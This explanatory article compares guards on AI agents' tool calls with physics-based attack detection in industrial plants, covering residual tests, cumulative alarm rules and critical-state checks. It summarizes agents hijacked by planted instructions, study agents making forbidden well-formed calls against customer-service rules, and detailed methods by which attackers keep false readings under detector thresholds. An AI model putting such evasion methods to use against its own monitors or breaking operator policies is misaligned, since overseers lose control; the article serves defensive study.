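# Checking AI agents' actions against a model of the world's state

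## Checking a message and checking the state of the world

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by operating other software, for example to read files, query databases, change bookings or send payments. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, each with a tool name and arguments. Agents make mistakes, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in an email or web page that it reads, so developers often put checks between an agent and its tools. Most of these are message checks, which use only the call itself: its format, its arguments, and whether the tool is on a permitted list. A state check also uses facts about the part of the world the call would change, or about what the agent has already done.

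The distinction is older than AI agents. Waterworks, power stations and chemical plants depend on operational technology, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Engineers have long compared the behaviour of such plants with mathematical models, at first to find broken equipment. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) traces that fault-detection work back more than four decades and describes how security researchers adapted its methods to detect attacks.

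### A water tank and a coding agent

A plant runs on a control loop. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) illustrates this with a water tank from the first stage of an experimental water treatment plant. The water is the process being controlled. A sensor above the tank measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller computes the next action and sends a command to an actuator, here a motorised valve on the inlet or a pump on the outlet, which turns the command into a physical change. The sensor then measures the level again, and the loop repeats.

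The level obeys a simple equation. If *h* is the height of the water, *A* the area of the tank's base, and *Q*<sub>in</sub> and *Q*<sub>out</sub> the flows in and out, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A}$$

Suppose the base measures 2 square metres, the inlet delivers half a cubic metre a minute and the outlet pump is off. With the inlet open, the level rises 25 centimetres a minute. The controller's command "open the inlet valve" is valid and byte-for-byte identical whether the water stands 50 centimetres or 5 centimetres below the rim, but the water reaches the rim in two minutes in the first case and twelve seconds in the second.

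Agents run in a loop too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. In one of Bolin's examples, the call gives the tool "shell" a folder to work in and a command that prints the file README.md. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of calls.

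The agent plays roughly the role of the controller. The tool call corresponds to the command, the tool to the actuator, and the tool's result to the sensor reading. The process is whatever the tools can change: files, orders, accounts. As with the full tanks, a tool call can be wrong because of the current state. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call to cancel a flight that has already departed. The same call might have been acceptable the day before.

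### Four kinds of check

Checks differ in how much they use besides the message, and each addition has to come from somewhere.

| What the check uses | What it needs as input | What it can ask about "open the inlet valve" |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | The command, plus a format definition, a permitted list or a list of suspicious patterns | Is this a valid command for this valve? |
| The message and the history of actions | A reliable log of earlier commands and approvals, in order and ideally with times | Did an operator approve the refill? How often has the valve moved in the last minute? |
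| The message and the current state | A trustworthy reading of the relevant facts at this moment | Is the tank already full? |
| The message and a predicted future state | The current state and a model of how actions change it | Will the tank overflow before the next reading? |

Every row but the first describes a state check, and working systems often combine several rows.

The firewall in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) checks almost nothing but the message. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies rules about the call's structure. The motivating example is a database query with a command to delete the audit log added at the end, an attack that is visible in the text. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled themselves. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate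 database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which one of the patterns treats as a sign of tampering. Such a scan cannot distinguish a deletion that the customer asked for from one that nobody asked for when the text of the two calls is the same.

A history check can show whether someone requested an action, provided that the request was recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of the form "an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that object". In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a confirmation tool and then deletes, which the rule allows. In another, the agent exports data with no approval in the log, and the rule flags a violation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses rules of the same form and stores the history as a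 graph of causes and effects that can span several agents. Industrial plants need history checks for similar reasons. Opening one circuit breaker is routine, but Ahmed and Zhou recount how malware cut power in Ukraine in 2016 by switching breakers open and closed in a fast, unusual pattern.

The log is the weak point, because the recordings Kekatos and colleagues used rarely included approvals and never included times. Without approvals in the log, the rule "no deletion without approval" becomes "no deletion", and a list of forbidden words would work just as well.

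Checks against the current state use fresh lookups instead of stored records. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 actions by a coding agent and confirmed that 9,595 rested on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings. More than 85% of these involved files, folders, or Python modules and names that were not where the agent assumed. Only about 13% broke the format that the tool required, which a message check can detect. StateMirror extracts the assumptions from a proposed call (this file exists, this module exports this name) and tests each one with a read-only lookup in the live workspace. If a lookup gives no clear answer, the call goes through.

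Errors like these mostly waste time. Calls that break an organisation's rules are more serious, and Sankar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that checking format does not catch them. They ran five language models, without any guard, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks each, then replayed the recordings through a formal version of the retail, airline and telecom rules. The agents made 312 calls that were invalid in form or addressed to a tool they did not have, and none of these took effect. At least 33 forbidden calls did take effect. All of them were well-formed, so a check on format alone would have let them through. Fourteen broke a rule about the current state, 17 broke a rule about earlier events, such as the requirement to look up a booking before cancelling it, and three did something the policy forbids altogether (one call counts twice). The true number is probably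 higher, because a replay cannot establish whether a customer had consented.

A checker that reads the database can also miss violations. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative conversations, includes a checker called Tool-Guard that uses the tool call's arguments, the database and the results of earlier lookups, but not the dialogue. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that is broken only in the messages between the customer and the agent.

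The fourth kind of check predicts what an action would lead to. This can be straightforward in a plant, where Urbina and colleagues describe a safety check that computes the future state from a physical model and raises an alert if, say, the pressure in a tank would exceed its limit. For agents, *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make the prediction. The model takes a compact description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety policies, the most recent steps and the agent's current plan, and describes in words the immediate effect and the likely longer-term consequences. Chen and colleagues observed an agent that planned to change the system-wide version of Python to get a project running. The change would solve the immediate problem but break other services that depend on the old version, so a check that considered only the present would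 probably pass it. SafePred's predictions are much less certain than the plant's, however, because they come from a model's general knowledge of computers rather than from an equation.

### The heating failure in Lviv

Well-formed commands have done damage outside the laboratory. Late on 22 January 2024, during sub-zero weather, attackers began to disrupt a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. Repairs took almost two days. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, written for the industrial security company Dragos, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) reconstruct the attack from details shared by Ukraine's security service. They estimate that it affected more than 600 apartment buildings. According to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, the security service spoke of 600 households, which would be far fewer people.

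The attackers sent commands to the heating controllers over Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many kinds of industrial devices still use. FrostyGoop, the malware that Dragos believes they used, implements just three Modbus commands: read a group of registers (the memory cells that hold a device's inputs, outputs and settings), write one register, and write several. Ordinary control software uses the same commands. After the attack the controllers reported false measurements, the heating system ran on those measurements, and the heat failed. The attackers also downgraded the controllers' firmware to a version without the monitoring functions that the company relied on, so the operators could not see what was happening.

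The Modbus commands would have passed a format check. A list of permitted senders might well have stopped them, since they came directly from the attackers' machines, and Dragos offers its customers an alert for that case. Checking the commands against the state of the heating system would have been hard because the controllers, the natural source of temperature readings, were reporting false ones. A useful state check would have needed a thermometer separate from the controllers.

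CPS-VO's *Semantic Security Monitoring for Industrial Control Systems*, an online summary of a University of Illinois project that began in 2013, uses the term "semantic attack" for such an attack when even the sender looks right. The attacker's malicious actions drive a process into an unsafe state without any obvious warning sign at the protocol level.

### False alarms, misses and the word "stateful"

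A check can raise a false alarm, which is an alert on acceptable behaviour, or it can miss a violation. A false alarm that also stops the action is a false block. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. The rules missed 577 of 1,931 successful attacks (about 30%) and raised false alarms on 36 of the 123 runs that contained no attack (29%). Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to pick out runs for human review but too imprecise for blocking actions.

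Neither figure means much without the other. Urbina and colleagues point out that a rule which never raises an alert has no false alarms.

"Stateful" has different meanings in work on plants and work on agents. In work on plants, it describes an alarm rule. A detector computes the residual, which is the difference between the value a model predicted and the value the sensor then reported. Urbina and colleagues call a test stateless if it evaluates each residual separately, and stateful if it tracks residuals over time. Both tests concern the state of the plant, so a "stateless" detector can be a good state check. In work on agents, Kekatos and colleagues use "stateful" for rules that depend on earlier events in a session. "Single-step test" and "cumulative test" are plainer names for the two alarm rules, and using them reserves the word "state" for facts about the world.

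### Physical laws and written rules

The likeness between a plant and an agent's workplace is an analogy, and how far it holds needs testing. The obvious difference is in what governs the state. A plant has to follow what Urbina and colleagues call "immutable laws of nature". If the inlet is open and the outlet shut, the water must rise, so a flat level reading shows that something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the command, even if nobody knows who the attacker is or what they want. A file system or a bank account follows only rules that people wrote. A program can credit one account without debiting another unless a programmer has prevented it, and the next release of the software may change those rules.

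It is also harder to predict what a software action will do. A valve opens or closes, whereas a general shell command can do almost anything the computer can. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues' checker stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effect, and nearly half of those were shell commands. Agents also differ from industrial controllers, which follow a known algorithm. Engineers can run a second copy of a controller's algorithm and raise an alarm when the two produce different commands, but no such algorithm gives the right next tool call for an agent.

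One large advantage of software is that its state can often be read directly. A plant's checker has to estimate the water level from a noisy sensor, but a software checker can look up whether a file exists, and StateMirror typically checks a call in about 1.5 milliseconds. But an exact record can still be false. A database may list a parcel as delivered when it never left the warehouse, and there is no conservation law that would reveal the error.

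## Predicting sensor readings and testing the difference

A plant's detector can expose a false sensor reading by comparing it with a prediction based on physical laws. A model of the process predicts the next reading from earlier readings and, in the better designs, from the commands the controller has sent. The detector then computes the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and applies an alarm rule to determine whether the residuals are large enough, or have lasted long enough, to report. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares the main choices of model and alarm rule, and most of what follows is based on its experiments.

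### Models from physics and models from data

The simplest models come straight from a physical law. If a sensor measures a water tank once a second, the equation for its level becomes

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{Q^{in}_k - Q^{out}_k}{\text{area}}$$

where *h*<sub>k</sub> is the level at second *k* and the two *Q*s are now the volumes that flow in and out during that second. The valve and the pump are each either on or off, so each flow is a known constant or zero. The model needs no training data, only the area, the two flow rates and the commands. For the 2-square-metre tank described earlier, it adds 0.42 centimetres for each second that the inlet is open and the pump is off. If the last reading was 60.00 centimetres, the prediction is 60.42. If the sensor then reports 60.12, the residual is 0.30 centimetres in size.

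Few processes are this simple. When nobody can write down the equation, engineers fit a model to recordings of the plant, which they call system identification. An autoregressive model uses nothing but a sensor's own past:

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 y_k + \alpha_2 y_{k-1} + \dots + \alpha_N y_{k-N+1}$$

Here *y*<sub>k</sub> is the latest reading, *N* is the number of past readings used, the *α*s are fixed weights (with *α*<sub>0</sub> a constant), and the hat on *y* marks a prediction. Fitting chooses the weights that minimize the squared residuals on the recordings. For example, with two past readings, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant, the model continues a straight line, so after 60 and 61 it predicts 62. Anyone who can record a sensor can build such a model without knowing what the sensor measures. But the model does not include the commands, so when the controller opens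 a valve, the predictions rise only after the readings have started to rise.

A linear state-space model does include them. It consists of two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + \varepsilon_k$$
$$y_k = C x_k + D u_k + e_k$$

The state *x*<sub>k</sub> is a list of numbers that describe the process, and sensors may not measure all of them. The list *u*<sub>k</sub> holds the commands and *y*<sub>k</sub> the readings. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how commands change it, and *C* how the readings depend on the state. *D* covers any instant effect of a command on a reading and is usually zero, because physical processes take time to respond. The last terms, *ε*<sub>k</sub> and *e*<sub>k</sub>, are random disturbances to the process and noise in the sensors, both zero on average. For the tank, the state is the level, *A* and *C* are both 1, and *B* divides the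 inflow and the outflow by the area and gives the outflow a minus sign.

Some of the state is hidden, so the detector has to estimate it. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the state, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects the estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the sensor is relative to the model. Multiplying the estimate by *C* gives the predicted reading.

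### Two alarm rules

Even a perfect model leaves residuals, because sensors are noisy. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) treats the alarm rule as a choice between two hypotheses: the residuals have the same statistics as in normal operation, or something has changed.

The single-step test raises an alert whenever the size of the latest residual, |*r*<sub>k</sub>|, reaches a threshold *τ*. The cumulative test, which engineers call CUSUM, keeps a running total *S* that starts at zero:

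$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

At every step, the test adds the size of the residual to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance *δ*. If the total would become negative, the test sets it to zero. When the total exceeds a threshold *τ*, the test raises an alert and resets the total to zero.

The allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or the total would climb to an alarm without any attack. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) gives the matching condition for a detector that combines several sensors. This detector scales the residuals by their normal variation and adds up their squares. Its allowance has to exceed the number of sensors, which is the average of that sum in normal operation. The cumulative method descends from a test that reaches a decision in the shortest time for given error probabilities.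 Unlike that test, it can raise alarms repeatedly.

Suppose *δ* is 0.002 metres, the alarm threshold is 0.05 metres, and a tampered sensor understates the rise in the tank's level by 0.003 metres every second. The total grows by 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001 metres a step. It reaches the threshold after 50 steps and exceeds it at step 51, which triggers the alarm. By then the reported level is about 15 centimetres below the real one. A single-step test with a threshold of 0.01 metres would never raise an alarm, however long the attack continued, because no residual is larger than 0.003 metres.

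If the attacker understates the rise by 0.0019 metres a second instead, each step would lower the total, so it stays at zero. Any steady residual that does not exceed *δ* goes undetected by the cumulative test. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the threshold only determines how long a residual above *δ* can last. The defender would have to lower *δ*, which requires a better model or a less noisy sensor to make residuals smaller in normal operation.

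### How much a well-informed attacker can hide

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the model, the alarm rule and the thresholds. They work out the attack that gains the most at each step without raising an alert. Against the single-step test, the attacker shifts every reading away from its prediction by almost the whole threshold. Against the cumulative test, the attacker can use up the threshold by shifting the first reading by *τ* + *δ*, but can then shift each later reading by only *δ*.

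If each prediction starts from the last reported reading, these shifts add up. With the thresholds in the example above, the gap between the reported and the true level can grow as follows.

| Time since the attack began | Single-step test, threshold 1 cm | Cumulative test, *δ* = 0.2 cm, threshold 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 10 seconds | 10 cm | 7 cm |
| 1 minute | 60 cm | 17 cm |
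| 2 minutes | 120 cm | 29 cm |

The cumulative test is worse for the first six seconds and better after that. The comparison is only an illustration, because a fair one would first set both thresholds to give false alarms equally often. But it does show how weak a loose single-step threshold is. With the inlet open, the real level in this tank rises by 0.42 centimetres a second, so the attacker could report a *falling* level without setting off an alarm.

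The single-step test does better in the long run only if its threshold is below *δ*. But *δ* is close to the size of normal noise, so a threshold that low causes many false alarms.

The cumulative test also ignores the sign of each residual, so a sensor that always reads slightly low looks the same as one that reads low half the time and high the other half. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) therefore adds tests of whether the residuals still look random, including in their signs. An attacker can then no longer push steadily in one direction. The best remaining attack makes the residual as large as the main test allows, as often as possible, and fills the steps in between with residuals of the opposite sign that are as close to zero as possible. The added tests therefore reduce the exposure to attack but don't eliminate it.

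### Why the detection rate misleads

Researchers usually judge a detector by launching attacks and counting how many it catches. Urbina and colleagues began this way, in a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a pump adds hydrochloric acid to control the water's pH, which is lower when the water is more acidic. The controller turns the pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. Below a pH of 5, the water damages membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

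Their crude first model assumed that the pH starts falling by 0.1 a step 35 steps after the pump starts, and starts rising by 0.1 a step 20 steps after the pump stops. They set each test to a false-alarm probability of 1% and inserted a device between the controller and the field equipment, which was possible because the protocol does not authenticate messages. In the first attack, the device reported a falsely high pH, so the pump kept running, and both tests raised an alarm. In the second, the pump did not stop when commanded but reported that it had, and only the cumulative test raised an alarm. That test also detected every one of several random attacks, so it would have scored 100% on the usual measure.

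That score depends on the choice of attacks. An attacker who knows the threshold can design an attack that stays below it, and if the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker can switch to a weaker one. The detection rate against such an attacker is 0% at every threshold, however good the detector is.

Urbina and colleagues therefore replace the detection rate with two measures: the largest deviation an attacker can cause per unit of time without raising an alarm, and the expected time between false alarms. For each threshold, they compute the worst undetected attack and record how far it moves the process. They also run the detector on data without attacks and divide the length of the recording by the number of alarms. Each threshold gives one point on a curve, and the better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. Earlier work on electricity theft used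 a similar measure of harm, the most that a customer with a tampered meter could steal without detection.

They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm *rate* because a rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector makes a decision every second, and about every six weeks if it makes one every hour. A cumulative test complicates this further because it can in effect postpone its decision until the next reading. Rates also look deceptively low when attacks are rare.

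The new measure covers only attackers who want to stay hidden. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers would accept detection in exchange for faster damage. Stopping those attackers depends on whether anyone can respond before the tank overflows.

### Tank and acidity results

Urbina and colleagues next applied the measure to a water tank in the same plant. The controller opens the inlet when the level falls to 0.5 metres and closes it when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An abrupt false reading fails here. When the researchers reported 0.1 metres while the real level was 0.5, the residual rose far above the threshold. A patient attacker instead reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one. To cause an overflow, the attacker has to make the real level rise 0.6 metres while the reported level rises 0.3, so the false readings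 have to omit half of the rise.

They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-step test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms prevented any spill. Both tests used the same mass-balance equation.

This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the average of 170 minutes between false alarms is a rough estimate, based on about three false alarms in an eight-hour recording without attacks. Urbina and colleagues consider this rate tolerable, though it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day for a single tank.

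The acidity results are less reassuring. The pH responds to the acid in a delayed and nonlinear way, so Urbina and colleagues fitted more elaborate models. One was linear, of order 20 (the order is a rough measure of a model's complexity), and two were nonlinear, of orders 50 and 100. They used all three with the cumulative test and computed ten undetected attacks, which averaged four minutes. The attacker could eventually push the pH below 5 whichever model was used, needing more than five minutes with the most complex model and less than three with either of the others.

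The comparison also covers only settings that produce about 30 or more false alarms an hour, which no operator would tolerate. A few extra minutes are useful only if something else, such as a second pH probe that the attacker does not control, can reveal the problem in that time.

The tank and the acid stage differ mainly in how well the model fits. The tank's equation is almost exact, so its normal residuals are small, and the defender can set a tight allowance and threshold without many false alarms. With a poor model, the defender has to loosen both, and an attacker can do more without being detected.

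### Monitoring a utility from its network traffic

Researchers working on a testbed know what every valve and sensor does, but someone monitoring a working utility may have only its network traffic. *Through the eye of the PLC* (Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector for this situation. It was meant to catch attacks that change the configuration of the programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Existing intrusion detectors missed these attacks because they did not consider what the values in the traffic meant for the process.

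The detector of Hadziosmanovic and colleagues reads the values of the plant's variables from passing messages, sorts the variables by how they behave over time, and models each one's regular behaviour. It needs no description of the plant. For values that change continuously, such as a water level, it fits a separate autoregressive model to each variable. It raises an alert if a reading leaves its permitted range or, in a single-step test, differs too much from the prediction.

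Hadziosmanovic and colleagues tried this on traffic from two working water treatment plants that serve about a million people in total. The detector could find direct attacks on process control. They only explored its potential for detecting subtler attacks, in which someone falsifies the measurements from field devices. They concentrated on how closely the models matched normal operation, because there are too few real attacks to calculate a meaningful detection rate. A close match means few false alarms, but it does not show how much an attacker could hide.

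Urbina and colleagues studied that question using more than 200 gigabytes of traffic from a large water utility in the United States. The network had 106 controllers under one central master, and some had more than a thousand registers. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5% were constant, 5.3% took a few discrete values and 3.2% varied continuously. They fitted autoregressive models to the continuous signals, as Hadziosmanovic and colleagues had done, and compared the two alarm rules against undetected attacks lasting ten minutes.

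For the same time between false alarms, the cumulative test again limited the attacker more than the single-step test did. Raising the threshold of the single-step test allowed a larger shift at every step, while raising that of the cumulative test allowed little more than a larger shift at the start.

They also improved the models by using two signals for a prediction instead of one. Many variables in a plant move together, for example because one pump affects several of them, and a model of one variable cannot use this. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 pairs of signals with a statistically significant correlation in the recordings and chose one pair with a correlation of 0.9996. Under both alarm rules, an attacker who controlled only one of the two signals had less room to falsify its readings undetected, because those readings also had to fit the other signal. However, this result comes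 from one nearly identical pair, and most signals will not be so closely correlated with another.

Of the three data sources, the utility's traffic is the best for measuring false alarms, because it comes from a real plant in operation, but the worst for measuring damage. The researchers could not attack the running utility, so they inserted false values into the recordings and could not observe how the controllers and the water would have responded.

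### The power-grid simulation

Simulations have the opposite strengths. An attack on a pump may have to switch it on and off rapidly to stay hidden, which would wreck a real pump but not a simulated one. However, false alarms are less realistic in a simulation, because the detector's model only has to approximate another, more complex model instead of a real system.

Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid's frequency control, which aims to keep the frequency close to 60 hertz while customers' demand changes at random. A sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can damage generators and transmission equipment beyond repair. The attack began after 50 seconds, and the team tested all four combinations of model (autoregressive or state-space) and alarm rule (single-step or cumulative).

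The choice of model made the largest difference. With the state-space model, the attacker could move the frequency at most about a tenth as far as with the autoregressive model. An autoregressive model predicts the next reading from earlier ones, so if an attacker falsifies those readings gradually, its predictions drift with them. The state-space model also uses the commands to the generators. If the detector can trust those commands, a false frequency reading has to match their expected effect to avoid detection, so the attacker can alter the readings much less. Only the state-space model with the cumulative test kept the deviation below half a hertz.

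The cumulative test did better with both models except at extremely low thresholds, where the single-step test allowed less deviation, as expected from the arithmetic of *δ*. These thresholds caused a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. A second simulation, of a grid with 14 nodes, had the same exception, where the single-step test was better for frequency when false alarms came less than 80 seconds apart, and for voltage when they came less than five seconds apart.

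How far an attacker could push the frequency undetected also depended on the type of controller. A proportional controller responds only to the current error, and an attacker who had taken over the generators' control input could hold the frequency far from 60 hertz without raising an alarm. A proportional-integral controller also responds to the sum of past errors, so its correction grows for as long as the deviation lasts. The state-space model predicts the effect of this correction, so the attacker has to weaken the attack to stay hidden, until nothing is left of it. The temporary deviation can still be large, so Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring the largest deviation during an attack rather than the deviation at its end. Proportional-integral control did not help against false sensor readings, and several such controllers in parallel can make a grid unstable.

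Attacks on actuators are also generally harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker who controls a sensor can choose the exact number it reports, but one who controls a generator has to predict what an uncompromised sensor will show, which depends on how much electricity customers use. The simulated attacker knew future demand exactly, which no real attacker does, so real attacks of this kind would have to be more cautious.

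In the testbed, the utility's traffic and the simulations, the cumulative test was better at any threshold an operator might use. There is less evidence about how much better it was. Apart from the tank, the main comparisons cover settings in which false alarms occur at least once every 17 minutes or so, much too often for most control rooms. They also provide little evidence about how a detector performs on data unlike those used to build its model.

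Most earlier research had used the single-step test. Urbina and colleagues suspect that control theorists preferred it because they could prove theorems about it, but the mathematics of cumulative tests quickly becomes intractable for realistic systems. The cumulative test is still in use. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) applies it to a more detailed grid model and sets both the allowance and the threshold from past residuals, although a theoretical method exists. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* cites both the recommendation and the idea of comparing detectors by the damage an undetected attacker can do.

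### When the residual stays at zero

In all these experiments, the attacker produced some residual and kept it below the threshold. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make the sensors report exactly what the model predicts from the legitimate commands, while the actuators do something else. The residual is then zero apart from ordinary noise, and no alarm rule can detect the attack, because the detector receives no information about the real process.

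Sometimes an attacker needs much less control. Power companies estimate the state of the grid from many measurements at once, using only the second of the two state-space equations, and then check whether the measurements fit the estimate. Urbina and colleagues describe a way around this check that Liu and colleagues found in 2009. The attacker adds to the measurements exactly the change that a move to another grid state would produce. The estimate then moves to that state, and the false measurements fit it as well as the true ones fit the original estimate, so the residual does not change.

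A detector's ability to find attacks therefore depends on which parts of the control loop are trustworthy. Urbina and colleagues analyze the combinations for a monitor that reads the messages between the controller and its field devices. If any two of the controller, the sensors and the actuators are trustworthy, the monitor can detect an attack on the third. Trustworthy sensors alone are usually enough, except in certain plants where a carefully chosen sequence of actuator movements leaves no trace in the readings. If only the controller or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack can go undetected.

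The position of the monitor matters for the same reason. A monitor is easiest to install higher up, on the network between the controllers and the control room, because the switches there can readily copy traffic to it. The utility's traffic came from that level. But a monitor there receives only what the controllers report. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges, exploited this by making a compromised controller send harmful speeds to the machines while reporting to the control room that everything was normal. A monitor next to the machines would have received the real commands and readings, but messages at that level are harder to interpret. On the testbed, they carried raw numbers without units in a format that the manufacturer had not published, so Urbina and colleagues had to work out the format from the electrical drawings and captured traffic.

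## Stopping valid commands that lead to dangerous plant states

Residual tests detect sensor readings that don't fit the commands, so they miss an attacker who sends ordinary commands and leaves the sensors alone. For example, if the attacker opens a tank's inlet, the water rises at the predicted rate and the residual stays near zero until the tank overflows. A second kind of check therefore determines whether a command leads to a state that the plant must never reach.

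Stopping these commands requires a list of the dangerous states. Nai Fovino, Masera and colleagues (2010) call each dangerous combination of values a critical state, and they argue in *Distributed Intrusion Detection System for SCADA Protocols* that listing them is realistic in industry. (Operators use SCADA systems to supervise a plant from a control room.) Engineers analyze most plants carefully before building them, and the machines respond to a limited set of commands under known physical conditions. The same list would be almost impossible to write for an open office network.

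### Two legal commands and a steam pipe

Their example is a pipe that carries high-pressure steam, with one valve at the inlet and another at the outlet. Operators may open or close either valve, but if the inlet is wide open while the outlet is nearly shut, the pressure can rise until the pipe bursts. Carcano, a co-author, gives thresholds for this in a doctoral thesis (2013). The rule is roughly "if the inlet is at least 70% open and the outlet is at most 20% open, raise an alert".

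Suppose both valves start half open and an attacker sends two commands.

| Step | Inlet | Outlet | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Command 1: set the outlet to 10% | 50% | 10% | Outlet only |
| Command 2: set the inlet to 90% | 90% | 10% | Both: critical |

A message check would accept both commands, since each is in the right format and within the valve's range. If the attacker reverses the order, the pipe passes through a different intermediate state, but the alert still comes at the second command. The same rule covers every longer sequence that ends in this state, including attacks nobody has seen before. A conventional intrusion detector would need a separate pattern for each sequence.

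Each message mentions only one valve, so the detector has to store the state of the other. It keeps a virtual image, which is a software copy of the registers in every controller. Carcano's prototype receives a copy of all traffic between the master station and the controllers. It pairs each request with its response, writes the new values into the image and evaluates the rules. Some values, such as temperatures, change without any command, so the prototype also queries the controllers, for example every five seconds. More frequent queries keep the image more current but put more load on the controllers and the network.

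A rule can combine any number of registers, and each rule has a severity from 1 to 5. In Carcano's simplified model of a nuclear reactor, a level-4 alert occurs when both the water in the vessel is hotter than 120 degrees and the cold-water pump is running at less than 40 revolutions per second.

Nai Fovino and colleagues concede that nobody could list all the critical states of a system with hundreds of devices, so they divide the plant into subsystems, each with its own detector, image and rules. When a local detector finds a critical state, it reports the affected services to a global detector. The global detector identifies the other services that depend on them and compares the result with a shorter list of plant-wide critical states.

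### Measuring the distance to danger

A rule of this kind raises an alert only once the plant is in the critical state. To get an earlier warning, Carcano measures how far away the nearest critical state is. Each rule gives every value *s*<sub>i</sub> a critical interval *I*<sub>i</sub>. The distance from a value to its interval is zero if the value lies inside, and otherwise the gap to the nearer end. The distance to the critical state *C* is the sum of these gaps:

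$$d(s, C) = \sum_i d(s_i, I_i)$$

When there are several rules, the smallest result is used. For the steam pipe, the distance is (70 − 50) + (50 − 20) = 50 at the start, 20 after the first command and 0 after the second.

A second version counts the values that are still outside their intervals, which gives two, one and zero. The count is often more informative about an attacker who sends commands, because a single command can move a valve from 50% to 90%. The sum also mixes units. When the reactor's water is at 100 degrees and its pump at 45 revolutions per second, Carcano adds 20 degrees to 5 revolutions per second and gets a distance of 25, which has no physical meaning.

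Some plants normally run close to a critical state, so Carcano learns a separate warning threshold for each rule. For example, a rule might forbid a temperature above 100 degrees while a drain valve is closed. In recordings of normal operation, the detector finds temperatures of 60, 75 and 81 degrees when the valve was closed. The highest is 19 degrees below the limit, so the threshold is 19, and 85 degrees with the valve closed would later trigger a warning. However, a single odd moment in the recordings can make the threshold too small. If the temperature had once reached 97 degrees with the valve closed, the threshold would be 3.

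Operators mostly need to know how much time they have before the plant reaches a critical state. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes later work by Castellanos and Zhou that estimates this time from the rate of change.

All these measures fail if the readings are false. Azzam and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which an attacker slowly biases the level sensor downwards. The controller lets in more liquid in response, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. The reported level and distance look safe throughout, and a conventional residual test raises no alarm before the real level crosses the safety limit. Azzam and colleagues therefore combine the two families. They calculate which real states an attacker could have reached without setting off the residual test, predict how those states could develop, and warn the operators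 if an unsafe state is reachable. The warning means only that a hidden attack *could* succeed, so it can appear when nobody is attacking.

### Fifteen days of laboratory traffic

Carcano tested the prototype in a laboratory where real pipes, valves and pumps imitate a power plant. The test traffic covered 15 days and mixed normal operation with simulated attacks aimed at critical states. Carcano also injected bursts of heavy traffic, because the image becomes inaccurate when the detector loses messages.

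The daily results add up to 270,028 alerts that the detector should have raised. It missed 86 of them and raised 517 false ones. Carcano reports that less than 1% of the alerts were false, but that percentage is low partly because the test included enough attacks to require about 18,000 alerts a day. The detector still raised about 34 false alarms a day, which operators would notice in a plant that is rarely attacked. The injected bursts probably made that number higher than it would be on a quiet network.

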